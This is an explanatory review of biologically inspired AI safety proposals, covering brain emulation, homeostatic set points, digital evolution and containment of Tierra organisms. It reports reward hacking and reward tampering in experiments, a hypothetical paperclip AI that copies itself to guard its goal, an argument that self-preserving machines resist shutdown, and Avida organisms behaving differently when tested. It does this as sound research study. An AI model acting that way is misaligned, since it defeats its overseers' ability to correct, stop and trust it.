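# The track record of biologically inspired proposals for safer AI architectures

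## Why biology is expected to make AI safer, and what counts as a test

Biologically inspired AI safety is the attempt to make artificial intelligence (AI) less harmful by modelling it on living things. Since the 1940s, when the first electronic computers were built, researchers have borrowed from how bodies keep their temperature steady, natural selection, ant colonies, the visual cortex, the nervous system of a millimetre-long worm, and the emotions of mammals. Most of them mainly wanted machines that worked better. Some also said that the machines would be safer, and enough time has passed to check many of those claims.

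How an AI system behaves depends on its architecture, its training data and its training objective. The architecture consists of the system's parts, how they connect, what kind of signal passes between them, and whatever else the builders fix before training starts. The training data are the examples or experiences the system learns from, and the objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. In a program that names the animal in a photograph, the architecture is the layers of artificial neurons and the connections between them, the data are the labelled photographs, and the objective is the share of wrong labels, which training lowers. Two programs with the same architecture can behave very differently if they are trained on different photographs.

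An architecture-level proposal is a claim that how engineers build a system, and not only what they train it on, makes it safer. The two can overlap. For example, a built-in hunger signal is a part of a robot that also changes what the robot learns to pursue. It counts as architecture because the designer added it, rather than the robot acquiring it through training. A safety claim is a stated expectation that a design will cause less harm than a named alternative. The alternative has to be named because almost any design is safer than some other design.

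### The argument from the brain

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest recent case for looking to biology. The roadmap argues that humans are the only known agents capable of general intelligence, and that they also cope with conditions far from anything they have met before, explore the world without too many disasters, work out what a speaker means, and cooperate. These traits depend on the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, so researchers who find out which features of the brain produce them may be able to build those features into machines.

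Patrick Mineault and colleagues sort the possible benefits under headings that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018. Robustness means responding safely to unexpected or hostile inputs. Specification means getting a system to do what its makers meant rather than what they literally asked for. Assurance means being able to check that it works as intended. Mineault, the lead author, gives an example of the robustness problem in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* A vision model correctly labels a photograph of Mineault's dog as a chihuahua, but confidently labels the dog a microwave after the photograph is altered with noise chosen to mislead the model and too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. A person still sees a dog, so the human visual system must be doing something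 that the model is not.

The roadmap covers eight lines of work, ranging from networks that predict how real neurons respond to images, through AI systems adjusted with brain recordings, to simulations of whole nervous systems. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that many of these proposals are embryonic and are described in white papers and blog posts. The last step in their argument needs the most defense, because a trait that depends on the brain's architecture can also depend on other things, and it can depend on so much of the architecture that copying any one part into an AI system would not reproduce it.

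### The 2018 simulation agenda

Six years earlier, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) had proposed a more concrete programme with two tracks. In one track, researchers would build realistic simulations of small animals, each with a body in a virtual world. They would start with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, then move to the fruit fly, with about a hundred thousand, and the zebrafish, with about ten million. AI researchers could then remove the biological constraints from these architectures and experiment with them.

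The other track began with human psychology. Sarma and colleagues suggested that human values might break down into reward systems common to all mammals (including play, fear, rage and care), human elaborations such as group loyalty and gift-giving, and the products of several thousand years of deliberation and culture. An AI system that started with this knowledge could learn the rest from fewer examples, so it would have fewer chances to do damage while learning.

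Sarma and colleagues expected the tracks to meet because insects already share many of the chemical systems of motivation found in vertebrates. They also proposed testing the simulated animals on the suites of small simulated tasks that safety researchers had begun to use on artificial agents. One such task checks whether an agent lets people interrupt it. They had "no illusions" about the difficulty, and they worried enough about unreliable findings in psychology to start collecting candidates for a replication project.

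The biology has advanced a lot since then. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes worm models that reproduce specific behaviours and whole-brain fly models that reproduce the known dynamics of particular circuits. The cost of mapping a neuron and its connections has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. OpenWorm, the open-science worm simulation that the 2018 paper relied on, has a working core, but a complete adult of 959 cells is still on its roadmap.

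These models are mostly simulations in the strict sense that they match some of an animal's outputs. An emulation would produce those outputs through the same internal causes. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that full emulations of the fly and zebrafish brains are three to eight years away, and that a human one is probably a few decades away.

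The safety half has made little progress. In the 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues give alignment, the problem of making machine behaviour accord with human values, as one of several motives for emulating brains. They also note that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation, and that most models still leave out neuromodulation, the diffuse chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits behave. That gap is awkward for the 2018 plan, which depended on this chemistry to link insect brains to human motives. Nobody appears to have published the results of putting a simulated worm, fly or fish through a safety suite. Safron and Hay later co-wrote *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment* (2022), which starts from active inference, a mathematical theory of how nervous systems model themselves and the world. Mineault and colleagues call the earlier programme prescient,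 which is fair, but they are praising the synthesis, which no results yet support.

### Two objections that pull in different directions

The obvious objection is that humans are not safe. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and Charbel-Raphael Segerie, of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, point out that natural intelligence has produced wars, genocides and the extinction of other species. They argue that the human species has survived because many layers of defence hold its members in check. These layers are an inborn capacity for empathy, the example of parents, explicit principles such as the Ten Commandments, law, the constant watch that people keep on one another, and finally police, prisons and armies.

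Only the inborn layer corresponds to architecture. The rest act on a brain from outside, during upbringing or afterwards. The argument from the brain takes well-behaved adults as its model, but all of them have been shaped by every layer, so it is hard to tell how much of their good behavior comes from architecture. Baldi and Segerie still hope that engineers can do at least as well as evolution, because evolution partly succeeded with empathy. They also warn against relying too heavily on the parallel, because AI systems, unlike brains, can be copied exactly and in large numbers.

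In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation in 2014, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, compares routes to human-level AI by how much each one requires its builders to understand what they are building. "Neuromorphic" AI, which takes elements from the brain without reproducing it faithfully, does badly by this measure. Bostrom likens it to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers, and makes the same complaint about brute-force use of genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution. Trying to copy a brain faithfully also risks producing AI that its builders don't understand, since the research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it succeeded.

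Eth (2018), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why Bostrom ranked the neuromorphic route as the least safe of the main ones. A neuromorphic system would be messier than one designed from scratch, and so harder to align with any chosen values. It would also lack safeguards such as compassion that a faithful copy of a human brain would inherit. Eth nevertheless wants faithful copies to come first, arguing that emulated people would think faster than biological ones and so have better odds of handling the later arrival of designed AI. However, *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, notes that a copy may need to be more exact to inherit human values than to do useful work. In that case, economically valuable copies would arrive before ones with human values.

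So copying everything brings in human aggression, and copying only a part may leave out whatever kept that aggression in check. Mineault and colleagues concede that humans wage war and are prejudiced, and propose to reproduce only specific good properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. Bostrom's objection applies to this plan unless the researchers understand what they are copying, and Mineault admits in The Transmitter that many of the most relevant aspects of cognition are still poorly characterised. Their better reply is that a brain-like system need only be safer than whatever people would otherwise build. That standard is reasonable, and it turns a philosophical dispute into a question of whether particular designs are safer than particular alternatives.

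### Five kinds of safety claim

The word "safe" covers at least five different promises in this field, and success with one is weak evidence for another.

A fault-tolerant system keeps working, or stops harmlessly, when some of its parts break. Builders of robot swarms claim this property, reasoning that an ant colony survives the loss of an ant. The chihuahua classifier lacked resistance to hostile inputs. Bounded goals are targets that an agent pursues only up to a point, as a thermostat stops heating once the room is warm. Proponents hope that an agent with many such goals will not sacrifice everything else to one of them. Benevolent motives are internal signals that work like empathy or guilt and steer an agent away from hurting others. Some researchers would build them in as innate drives modelled on those in the brain. A system is legible to inspectors if a person can look inside it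 and follow why it acted as it did. Researchers have claimed this for very small circuits modelled on the worm's.

DeepMind's headings cover most of these promises, though broken hardware doesn't clearly fit under any of them. The finer division is useful because a design can easily fulfil one promise without fulfilling another. A robot swarm that keeps working when some of its robots break will carry out a bad order as reliably as a good one. Similarly, making a machine legible may let an inspector find a harmful goal, but it doesn't remove the goal.

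### What counts as a test

Many of the claims about goals and motives concern agents trained to increase their reward, a number they receive after acting. Sarma and colleagues imagine a waste-management system with the goal of reducing pollution. If its reward is the fall in pollution recorded by its own sensors, it can earn reward by cleaning up or by dumping the waste in a neighbouring region, out of the sensors' range. Dumping the waste would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure while defeating its purpose. Sarma and colleagues see addiction as a counterpart in nature, which suggests that biological brains are not immune to the problem.

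A matched control is a comparison system identical to the one under test except that a plain component replaces the biological one. An episode from 2026 shows why it matters. In March the San Francisco company Eon Systems drew wide attention with a video in which a model built on a fly's connectome, the wiring diagram of its nervous system, controlled the body of a simulated fly. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Two weeks after the video, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made a simulated fly walk with the connectome of a worm. They had trained an artificial network, by trial and error, to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs.

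The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on whether a randomly connected network could do the same. A random network of the fly's size, with the same body and training, would be a matched control. The worm is not quite one, since its nervous system differs from the fly's in size as well as wiring. If the random network walked equally well, the fly's wiring would not explain the walking.

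A fair test also compares the biological method with a strong conventional defence. Mineault and colleagues ran a small experiment in which a network already hardened against attack stood in for the brain, and student networks learned from it to recognise simplified digits. With the smallest training set, students that learned only the teacher's answers got 45% right under attack, while those that also learned to match its internal activity got 62%. Training directly on adversarial examples, the standard defence, reached 68%, and combining the two methods added at most about one percentage point. In a further experiment with small colour photographs, noise in the teacher's activity reduced the benefit of imitation and eventually eliminated it, which matters because real brain recordings are noisy. They also found that most published work on brain data and robustness compares its networks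 only with undefended ones.

An adaptive test is designed to break the specific system being tested. For example, a vision model might shift each photograph by a random amount before processing it. An off-the-shelf attack computed for one fixed position may fail against this model, but an attacker who knows about the shifting can search for noise that works on average across many positions, and may well find it. Without an adaptive test, a high score may mean only that the attack was poorly suited to the system. This happens in gradient masking, where the attack software cannot compute a useful direction in which to change the image.

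Each claim gets one of four verdicts. A claim held up if the advantage survived a fair comparison and reappeared beyond the original conditions. It held up only in the original setting if the first results were sound but the advantage shrank or vanished elsewhere, or has not been shown to carry over. It failed if a fair test found no advantage over the named alternative, or found more harm. It was never tested if nobody has run an experiment that could have counted against it, even if the system performed well at other things. The safety half of the 2018 simulation agenda was never tested. Neither was the claim that a faithful copy of a human brain would inherit human decency, since no such copy exists.

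## Homeostasis, from Ashby's homeostat to agents with set points

The hope of giving machines bounded goals is about as old as the electronic computer. Its model is the body, which keeps its temperature near 37 °C in both cold and heat. Physiologists use the term homeostasis for keeping internal quantities near fixed target values, called set points, despite disturbance. In March 1948 W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, finished the homeostat, a machine that held four quantities steady and changed its own wiring when it could not.

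### The machine

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out to explain how a kitten that at first blunders towards a fire comes to sit at a comfortable distance from it. The kitten does not inherit this behaviour, and the nerve cells that produce it never touch the fire. Ashby asked what kind of mechanism would still improve its own behaviour under these conditions, and he built the homeostat to check that his answer worked.

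Ashby's homeostat had four identical units, which he adapted from Royal Air Force bomb-control equipment. Each unit had a pivoted magnet on top, and the quantity to hold steady was the magnet's angle from its central position. Each unit sent a current proportional to this angle to the other three, where it ran through a coil and pushed on the magnet. Each incoming current first passed through a switch that set its direction and a dial that set how much of it reached the coil.

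With some settings the pushes cancelled out, and if someone nudged one magnet, all four moved together until they were back at the centre. With other settings each push provoked a bigger one, and the magnets swung outwards faster and faster. The homeostat had a second mechanism for these cases. When a magnet strayed about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a stepping switch in that unit moved on by one position. This gave the unit's inputs new settings, taken from a table of random numbers. If the magnet was still out of bounds two or three seconds later, the switch stepped again. Once some combination brought the magnets back, the relay opened and the settings stayed as they were. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

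Ashby called a system that works this way ultrastable. The 45-degree limits represent the bounds within which an animal must keep its essential variables, such as body temperature, to stay alive. Ashby used the example of an aeroplane to explain how an ultrastable system differs from an ordinary regulator. If a mechanic connects an automatic pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will make every roll worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable pilot would also make the roll worse, but only until the tilt grew large enough to trigger a change of wiring, and after enough changes it would fly level.

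The machine did this in bench tests. In one run, Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the magnet was unstable under three new settings before a fourth brought it back. In another, he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine found a stable setting even though he had not thought of this complication when he designed it. When he removed the fibre, the magnets became unstable again because the new wiring was stable only with the fibre in place.

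Ashby was also frank about the homeostat's failures. He even welcomed them, because he wanted his copy of the brain to fail where brains do. If the limits that trigger rewiring are in the wrong place, the machine may seek "an inappropriate goal", or do nothing until its essential variables are already in danger. He compared this to a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, and whose mother had found her leaning unconcernedly against a hot stove. Trial and error also fails wherever the first error is fatal. For example, a homeostat connected to a powerful spring, set to go off at a particular position of the magnets, would do nothing to avoid that position.

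### The trouble with many variables

The worst failure was in scaling to larger systems. If each of N quantities has an independent chance p of settling in any given second, and all must settle in the same second, the average wait is 1/pᴺ seconds. When p is one half, the wait is 16 seconds for four quantities and about 12 days for twenty. For a thousand, Ashby calculated about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. Yet a human brain, with billions of nerve cells, adapts within the years of childhood.

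The wait is much shorter if the quantities can settle separately. When they settle one after another, and each stays settled while the next is still searching, the average wait is N/p, or 33 minutes for the thousand. (The book gives 8 minutes, an arithmetical error that doesn't affect the argument.) When they all search at the same time, the slowest of the thousand needs only seconds. But a machine made of a thousand unconnected parts cannot cope with a world in which one thing affects another. A learner driver, for example, has to coordinate hands and feet, but also has to learn to change gear without steering onto the pavement. Ashby spent the second half of the book on systems between the two extremes, whose parts connect only some of the time.

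The homeostat also had a defect now familiar to people who train neural networks. After adapting to a second environment, it usually lost its adaptation to the first and had to start from nothing when it went back. Ashby's claim that a machine can stabilize itself by random rewiring held up only in the original setting, a device with a handful of variables.

### From stability to safety

Ashby argued that a large ultrastable system would preserve itself, but he made no claims about safety. Such a system keeps any wiring that holds its own quantities within their limits, regardless of how that wiring affects everything else. By this standard, a heating system that kept a laboratory at 20 degrees by venting fumes into an occupied room next door would count as fully adapted.

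Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* gave the study of control in animals and machines its name. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he observed that people steer by feedback, which comes too late when a machine acts faster than its owners can follow. Anyone who starts such a machine therefore needs to check beforehand that its goal is what they actually want, and not just "a colorful imitation" of it.

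Two of Wiener's illustrations bear on set points. One is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A set point would have saved him, because a factory that aimed at a stock of ten thousand bottles would have stopped there. The other is W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works reports that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The wish was bounded, since the man asked for a fixed sum and got exactly that, but the harm lay in how the money came. A set point can therefore prevent the factory's overproduction but not the kind of harm the wish caused, and Wiener was warning about both.

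### Set points as a limit on goals

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, has argued since 2017 that homeostatic goals would make AI safer. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas, 2025) criticises agents that maximise some measure for ever, such as the imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Living things rarely behave like this. Too much food or warmth harms the need it was meant to serve, so an animal stops when it has had enough and turns to its most pressing need. Pihlakas argues that an AI with many such needs would lose more by neglecting the others than it could gain by overdoing one. If its target were a hundred paperclips, it would stop once it had made them, and it would be easier to interrupt than a maximiser. Pihlakas also asks why people talk about AI alignment and never about "cybernetic alignment",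 a fair question since much of the argument is control theory.

To put such needs into a learning agent, a designer has to turn them into a reward. The usual recipe comes from neuroscience. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, wanted to explain how the brain's system for regulating the body works together with its system for learning from reward. They define a drive that grows with the distance between the body's state and its set points:

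D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are numbers that shape the curve. With one quantity, and n twice as large as m, the drive is simply the squared distance from the set point. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an agent's energy has a set point of 10 and is now at 7, so its drive is 3² = 9. If it eats 2 units, its energy rises to 9 and its drive falls to 1, and the reward is the reduction in drive, 8. Eating 5 units takes its energy past the set point to 12, where the drive is 4 and the reward is 5. Eating 10 units takes it to 17, where the drive is 49 and the reward is −40. The largest possible reward is 9, from eating 3 units. The same meal also gives a larger reward when the agent is hungrier, as it should. If its energy started at 4, eating 2 units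 would give a reward of 20 instead of 8.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximises this reward over time also minimises its total deviation from the set points, provided both totals give less weight to later moments. The proof depends on that discounting. Without it, an agent could eat 10 units for a reward of minus 40, then burn off 7 for plus 49, and end up with the same total of 9 as an agent that ate sensibly. If the second step counts for only nine tenths as much as the first, the binge earns about 4, while the sensible meal still earns 9.

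The body cannot directly measure how much a mouthful of food will reduce its needs, so in the model it estimates this from taste and texture, and very palatable food can distort the estimate and cause overeating. A bounded drive therefore protects an agent only as well as the agent can measure that drive. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, also describes an extension in which the set point is itself under dynamic control. This is biologically realistic, but an agent whose set point can rise has a much weaker bound than the worked example suggests.

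### Machines with something to lose

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio made a different case for homeostasis, proposing that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as a goal of its own and a body that it can damage, perhaps made of soft materials full of sensors. They argued that such a machine would have a reason to care about what it does and would have something that works like feelings. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which builds on their work, defines this vulnerability as a loop in which an agent's condition affects its ability to look after that condition, so that "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart".

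Man and Damasio later tested the idea with Hartmut Neven of Google, on networks that classify pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. What a network perceived could raise or lower the learning rate of its own artificial neurons, so it had to recognise the pictures correctly to keep itself in working order. These networks adapted better than ordinary ones when the experimenters kept changing which label went with which picture, and the advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. The result is good evidence of adaptability, but the experiment could not have shown that a vulnerable machine treats anyone better.

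However, a machine that works to keep itself running has a standing reason to stop people from switching it off. Pihlakas, by contrast, counts easy interruption among the benefits of homeostasis. Whether a homeostatic machine resists shutdown depends on what its set points measure. An idle machine may well let someone switch it off if its set points cover paperclips and room temperature, but if they cover its own energy and integrity, as Man and Damasio want, shutdown is the largest disturbance it could face. Researchers who hope that care for oneself can grow into care for others add a mechanism that makes one agent's needs respond to another's.

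### Can language models keep a balance?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep quantities in balance. Pihlakas had previously worked on benchmarks that put agents with homeostatic needs into grid worlds. BioBlue drops the grid and keeps only numbers that change over time. In its simplest task, the model tries to keep a single level near a target. At each step the model chooses how much to add, and the simulation adds a random whole number between −5 and 3. This lowers the level by one unit a step on average, so a model that adds about one unit each time will do well. The model earns a point for every unit it adds, but if the level is more than ten units from the target, it loses ten points for every unit of the distance. The model can tell that adding far too much scores very badly, because every prompt contains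 the rules and the full history of its actions and rewards.

The second task has two such levels. In the third, the model harvests a resource that regrows faster when there is more of it. In the last, it divides its effort between two goods, each worth less the more of it the model already has. Each model played every task ten times, for 100 steps each time.

Some runs went well throughout, but in many others the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted. It pushed a level far beyond its target, sometimes by larger and larger amounts, or it attended to one objective and ignored the other even as the penalties accumulated. Sometimes it fell into a repetitive pattern that the task did not call for. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that the runaway behaviour lost reward, so it was not reward hacking. They suspect that the models were partly imitating their own earlier answers.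 For example, after a model has added 5 three times in a row, adding another 5 looks like the natural continuation.

The finding deserves some caution, because the researchers identified the patterns manually from logs, and both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. It also provides little evidence for or against homeostatic architecture, because the models were ordinary language models and the set points were only in the prompt. The experiment measures whether such a model can balance several needs described in its prompt. If anything, the failures are a reason to try building the set points into the model. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes to do that by using rewards with target ranges and diminishing returns in reinforcement learning and in the fine-tuning of language models. A fair test would train two copies of one model, one on those rewards and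 one on ordinary rewards, and compare how often each shows runaway behavior.

### A switch that turns off hunger

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, November 2026) tested a homeostatic reward much more directly. It trained agents in a small grid world where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent was rewarded for reaching the goal and also had three needs: for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with time. The agent's drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. Whenever the agent relieved a need, it earned a reward equal to the fall in drive.

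That number is also a ceiling. When the falls in drive over a whole episode are added together, every value in the middle cancels out:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Since the drive can never go below zero, the agent can earn at most 0.75 from its needs, even with discounting. People often see such a cap as a safeguard, reasoning that an agent won't go to much trouble to cheat for a small, fixed reward.

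Metoyer checked this by comparing agents that had an action that reset all three needs to zero, as if an animal could switch off its hunger without eating, with agents for which the same action did nothing. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second, similar task, they learned in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and in 0 of 20 with it.

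Giving up on the task was a bad choice even by the agents' own reward. Metoyer examined 200 layouts of each task and on every one found a route to the goal that earned more than 0.75, the most an agent can get without solving the task. The best of these routes used the switch once or twice and then went on to the goal. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, did not find them, and the agents' behaviour stayed close to random. The reward was sound in theory, but the problem arose in training. Proving what an agent should do under a given reward does not guarantee that training will produce that behaviour.

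The study also included a nearly matched control, in which agents had no needs and were rewarded only for reaching the goal. Under one training setting, these agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for agents with needs and a switch. When each press of the switch carried a penalty of 0.1, the agents with needs solved the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they solved it in only 3 of 20. These results contradict the claim that a bounded reward is safe from tampering, at least when tampering carries little or no penalty. Tampering made the agents useless rather than dangerous, but their world contained nothing to hoard and nobody to harm, so the experiment leaves open whether set points restrain an agent with real power.

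### Making the set points secure

The main theoretical objection concerns that kind of agent. A reader of Pihlakas's post illustrated it with an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is also lazy, meaning that it finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. Building a fortress around the bin would be too much work for a tiny increase in certainty. But the AI could rent a server, copy its own code with the laziness removed, and leave the copy to build the fortress. The reader argued that giving the AI more needs would not help, since it could meet those needs while the copy was building.

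The drive formula shows why the worry is hard to dismiss. Suppose there is a probability q that something will empty the bin. An empty bin is 100 away from the set point, so its drive is 10,000, and the expected drive is 10,000 × q. If the paperclips are 99.99% safe, the expected drive is 1. If they are 99.9999% safe, it is 0.01. Each improvement reduces the expected drive by less than the one before, but still reduces it. There is no limit to the effort that can go into guarding even a limited number of paperclips, so an agent that plans ahead will keep adding precautions as long as the next one does more good than harm for the agent.

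Homeostasis also works partly by planning ahead. Keramati and Gutkin discuss animals that received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Over eight days the temperature drop gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to respond to the signal before the alcohol took effect. On the ninth day they got the signal without the injection, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with a homeostatic reward learned the same response. Like the fortress builder, though on a smaller scale, it acted before the disturbance arrived.

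Pihlakas accepts that the scenario is plausible but gives several replies. Homeostasis is necessary for a safe agent but was never meant to be sufficient. An agent that creates a copy remains responsible for whatever the copy does, and a properly built copy would share the original's other needs and notice if the fortress was harming them. Walls are a means to an end, and building more of them should bring diminishing returns, so at some point the resources are better used for another objective. Lastly, an order for 100 paperclips usually ends when the customer takes them away, so nobody needs the bin to hold 100 forever.

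The last reply is the strongest, and it works by giving up homeostasis. An agent that finishes a job and then stops caring has nothing left to guard, but a homeostatic agent is meant to keep a quantity at its set point against disturbance. The appeal to responsibility assumes an agent that already cares about being held responsible, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. Diminishing returns help when resources are scarce and the other needs are real, but they only slow the building down. They help least with a very capable agent, which can add another wall with almost no effort. Another reader approved of the design for agents of roughly human intelligence and speed that cannot make large numbers of copies of themselves, and that scope seems about right.

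No one tested whether set points make an agent less prone to extremes than an ordinary maximiser. The experiment would not be hard to set up. It needs a world with something to stockpile and occasional shortages, and two agents that differ only in whether their reward has a set point. Researchers would measure how much each agent takes from everyone else before it stops.

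## Evolutionary search, from digital organisms to language models

Ashby's homeostat drew new settings at random until one combination held its magnets steady, without using failed combinations to guide later draws. Evolutionary search also relies on random changes, but it compares many candidates and makes the next ones from those that did best. Its users have claimed that evolved programs are easy to contain, that selection can breed well-behaved agents, and, most recently, that a language model cheats less when evolved than when trained in the usual way.

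### Programs that copy themselves

In 1990 Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wrote a program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself, and ran it in a system he called Tierra. The program measured its own length, claimed a free stretch of memory of that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then did the same. Ray deliberately introduced errors to create variation. Some changed an instruction in memory. Others, which he called flaws, made an instruction give a slightly wrong result when it ran. *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life* explains that offspring do not inherit the flaw itself, but a flaw during copying can produce a garbled offspring, which passes the difference on.

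Tierra selected among these organisms without scoring them. When the memory filled up, it deleted the oldest programs first, but moved error-prone ones closer to deletion, so programs that copied themselves quickly and with few errors became common. Ray reports that they made their algorithms 5.75 times more efficient in a few hours, and that they evolved "unrolling the loop", a programming technique that does more work on each pass through a loop so that the program needs fewer passes. Parasites also evolved. They were only 45 instructions long because they had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead.

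In Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began at Caltech in 1993, organisms also copy themselves, but each has its own memory and gets extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Ofria and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that the hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned extra time, but in none of 50 when only the hardest one did. The experimenter therefore has a good deal of influence over what evolves, but only by choosing what to reward.

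### A container made of software

Ray worried about escape from the start. At first he planned to run the organisms on an isolated computer with metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port. He then settled on a virtual computer, a program that imitates a machine nobody has built. By 1995 he was at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) asked people across the internet to donate spare computing time so that the organisms could spread from machine to machine and perhaps repeat the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms some 540 million years ago.

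The proposal makes its safety claim in a section headed *Containment*. Since no real machine can run Tierra's instructions directly, "the digital organisms can only execute on the virtual machine". Anywhere else they are data, and no more likely to run than a Macintosh program on an IBM PC. The organisms would not escape by moving between machines, because the Tierra server, an ordinary program that does not evolve, would handle the transfer. According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, an organism can only suggest an address, which the server replaces with the closest address of a machine that also runs Tierra. The organism would therefore land inside the reserve whatever address a mutation produced.

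Ray compared the arrangement to e-mail. He argued that nobody controls the people who write messages, some of whom are malicious, but their messages do no harm because they are just data. The comparison was already out of date, because in November 1988 the Morris worm had spread to thousands of computers, partly through a debugging feature in the mail program sendmail that let a message carry commands for the receiving machine to run. Data is harmless only if the program that handles it can't be made to run it as commands, so Ray's claim depended on how well he and his colleagues had written the server.

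Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project. At the first Tierra workshop, Shimomura distinguished what designers want a system to do, what they think it does, and what it actually does, which only testing can show. Everyone present dismissed a mass escape of organisms as unrealistic. They worried more that someone might design an organism that did useful work for its owner, such as breaking codes, and release it into the reserve. Ray replied that leaner competitors would soon displace it, as the rainforest displaces planted bananas, but agreed that an attacker could flood the reserve from fake machines. The group also noticed that the way organisms measured a remote machine's speed might reveal whether its owner was at the keyboard.

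There was less testing than discussion. Ray had borrowed computers at several institutions so that Shimomura could experiment on a live network, but *A network experiment* records that Shimomura did not want to do this during the workshop. *Second Tierra Workshop Report* (Ray, 1996) lists a session on Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert the system. *Results* describes three runs between November 1996 and January 1997, each lasting a few days, on about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe. These runs were meant to study evolution, in particular whether organisms would keep specialised cells, rather than to look for escape routes.

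No escape seems to have been reported in the decades since, but the claim held up only in the original setting. Tierra's organisms were tiny, and selection could have led them out only if each step towards the exit had produced more copies, which a partial escape did not. That protection doesn't apply to a system that can plan its way out, or to one that needs real files and a real network to do its job.

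### Breeding good behaviour

A container limits where an evolved program can act but doesn't improve its behavior. The political scientist Robert Axelrod provided some of the best early evidence that selection can. In 1987 he evolved strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but a player who defects while the other cooperates does even better. Each strategy chose its move based on the previous three rounds and was scored on how well it played against eight fixed opponents. Most of the 40 runs produced something like tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

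In 11 runs, however, the typical strategy scored substantially better than tit for tat. It defected on the first move, used the response to identify its opponent, exploited the one that tolerated defection, and restored cooperation with most of the others. Selection favored cooperation because it usually raised the score, but it also favored exploiting an opponent that allowed it.

Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2007 in robots that searched for food and could signal to one another with lights. When the robots in a colony were genetically similar and the experimenters selected whole colonies, the robots evolved signals that helped others find food. When the robots were unrelated and the experimenters selected individuals, deceptive signals evolved and the colonies gathered less. Selection can therefore produce cooperation if the scoring rewards it, but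 the designer then faces the difficulty of designing such a score.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) is about how hard it is to get a score right. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and dozens of colleagues collected its cases from their own laboratories and others. Karl Sims wanted to evolve virtual creatures that could walk or crawl, and scored them on speed. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that moved fast by falling over. Westley Weimer's team used evolution to repair a faulty program for sorting lists. The repaired version always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted because it had nothing out of order.

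Robert Feldt's case is more worrying. He evolved controllers for a cable that stops aircraft as they land, and scored them on keeping the forces on the plane and pilot low. Evolution soon produced controllers with near-perfect scores. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfect landing where a real pilot would have died. The search found this bug without being designed to look for one, which is also a reason not to assume that a software container is secure.

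Lehman and colleagues also describe Avida organisms that evolved to behave differently when a researcher tested them than they did in the main population.

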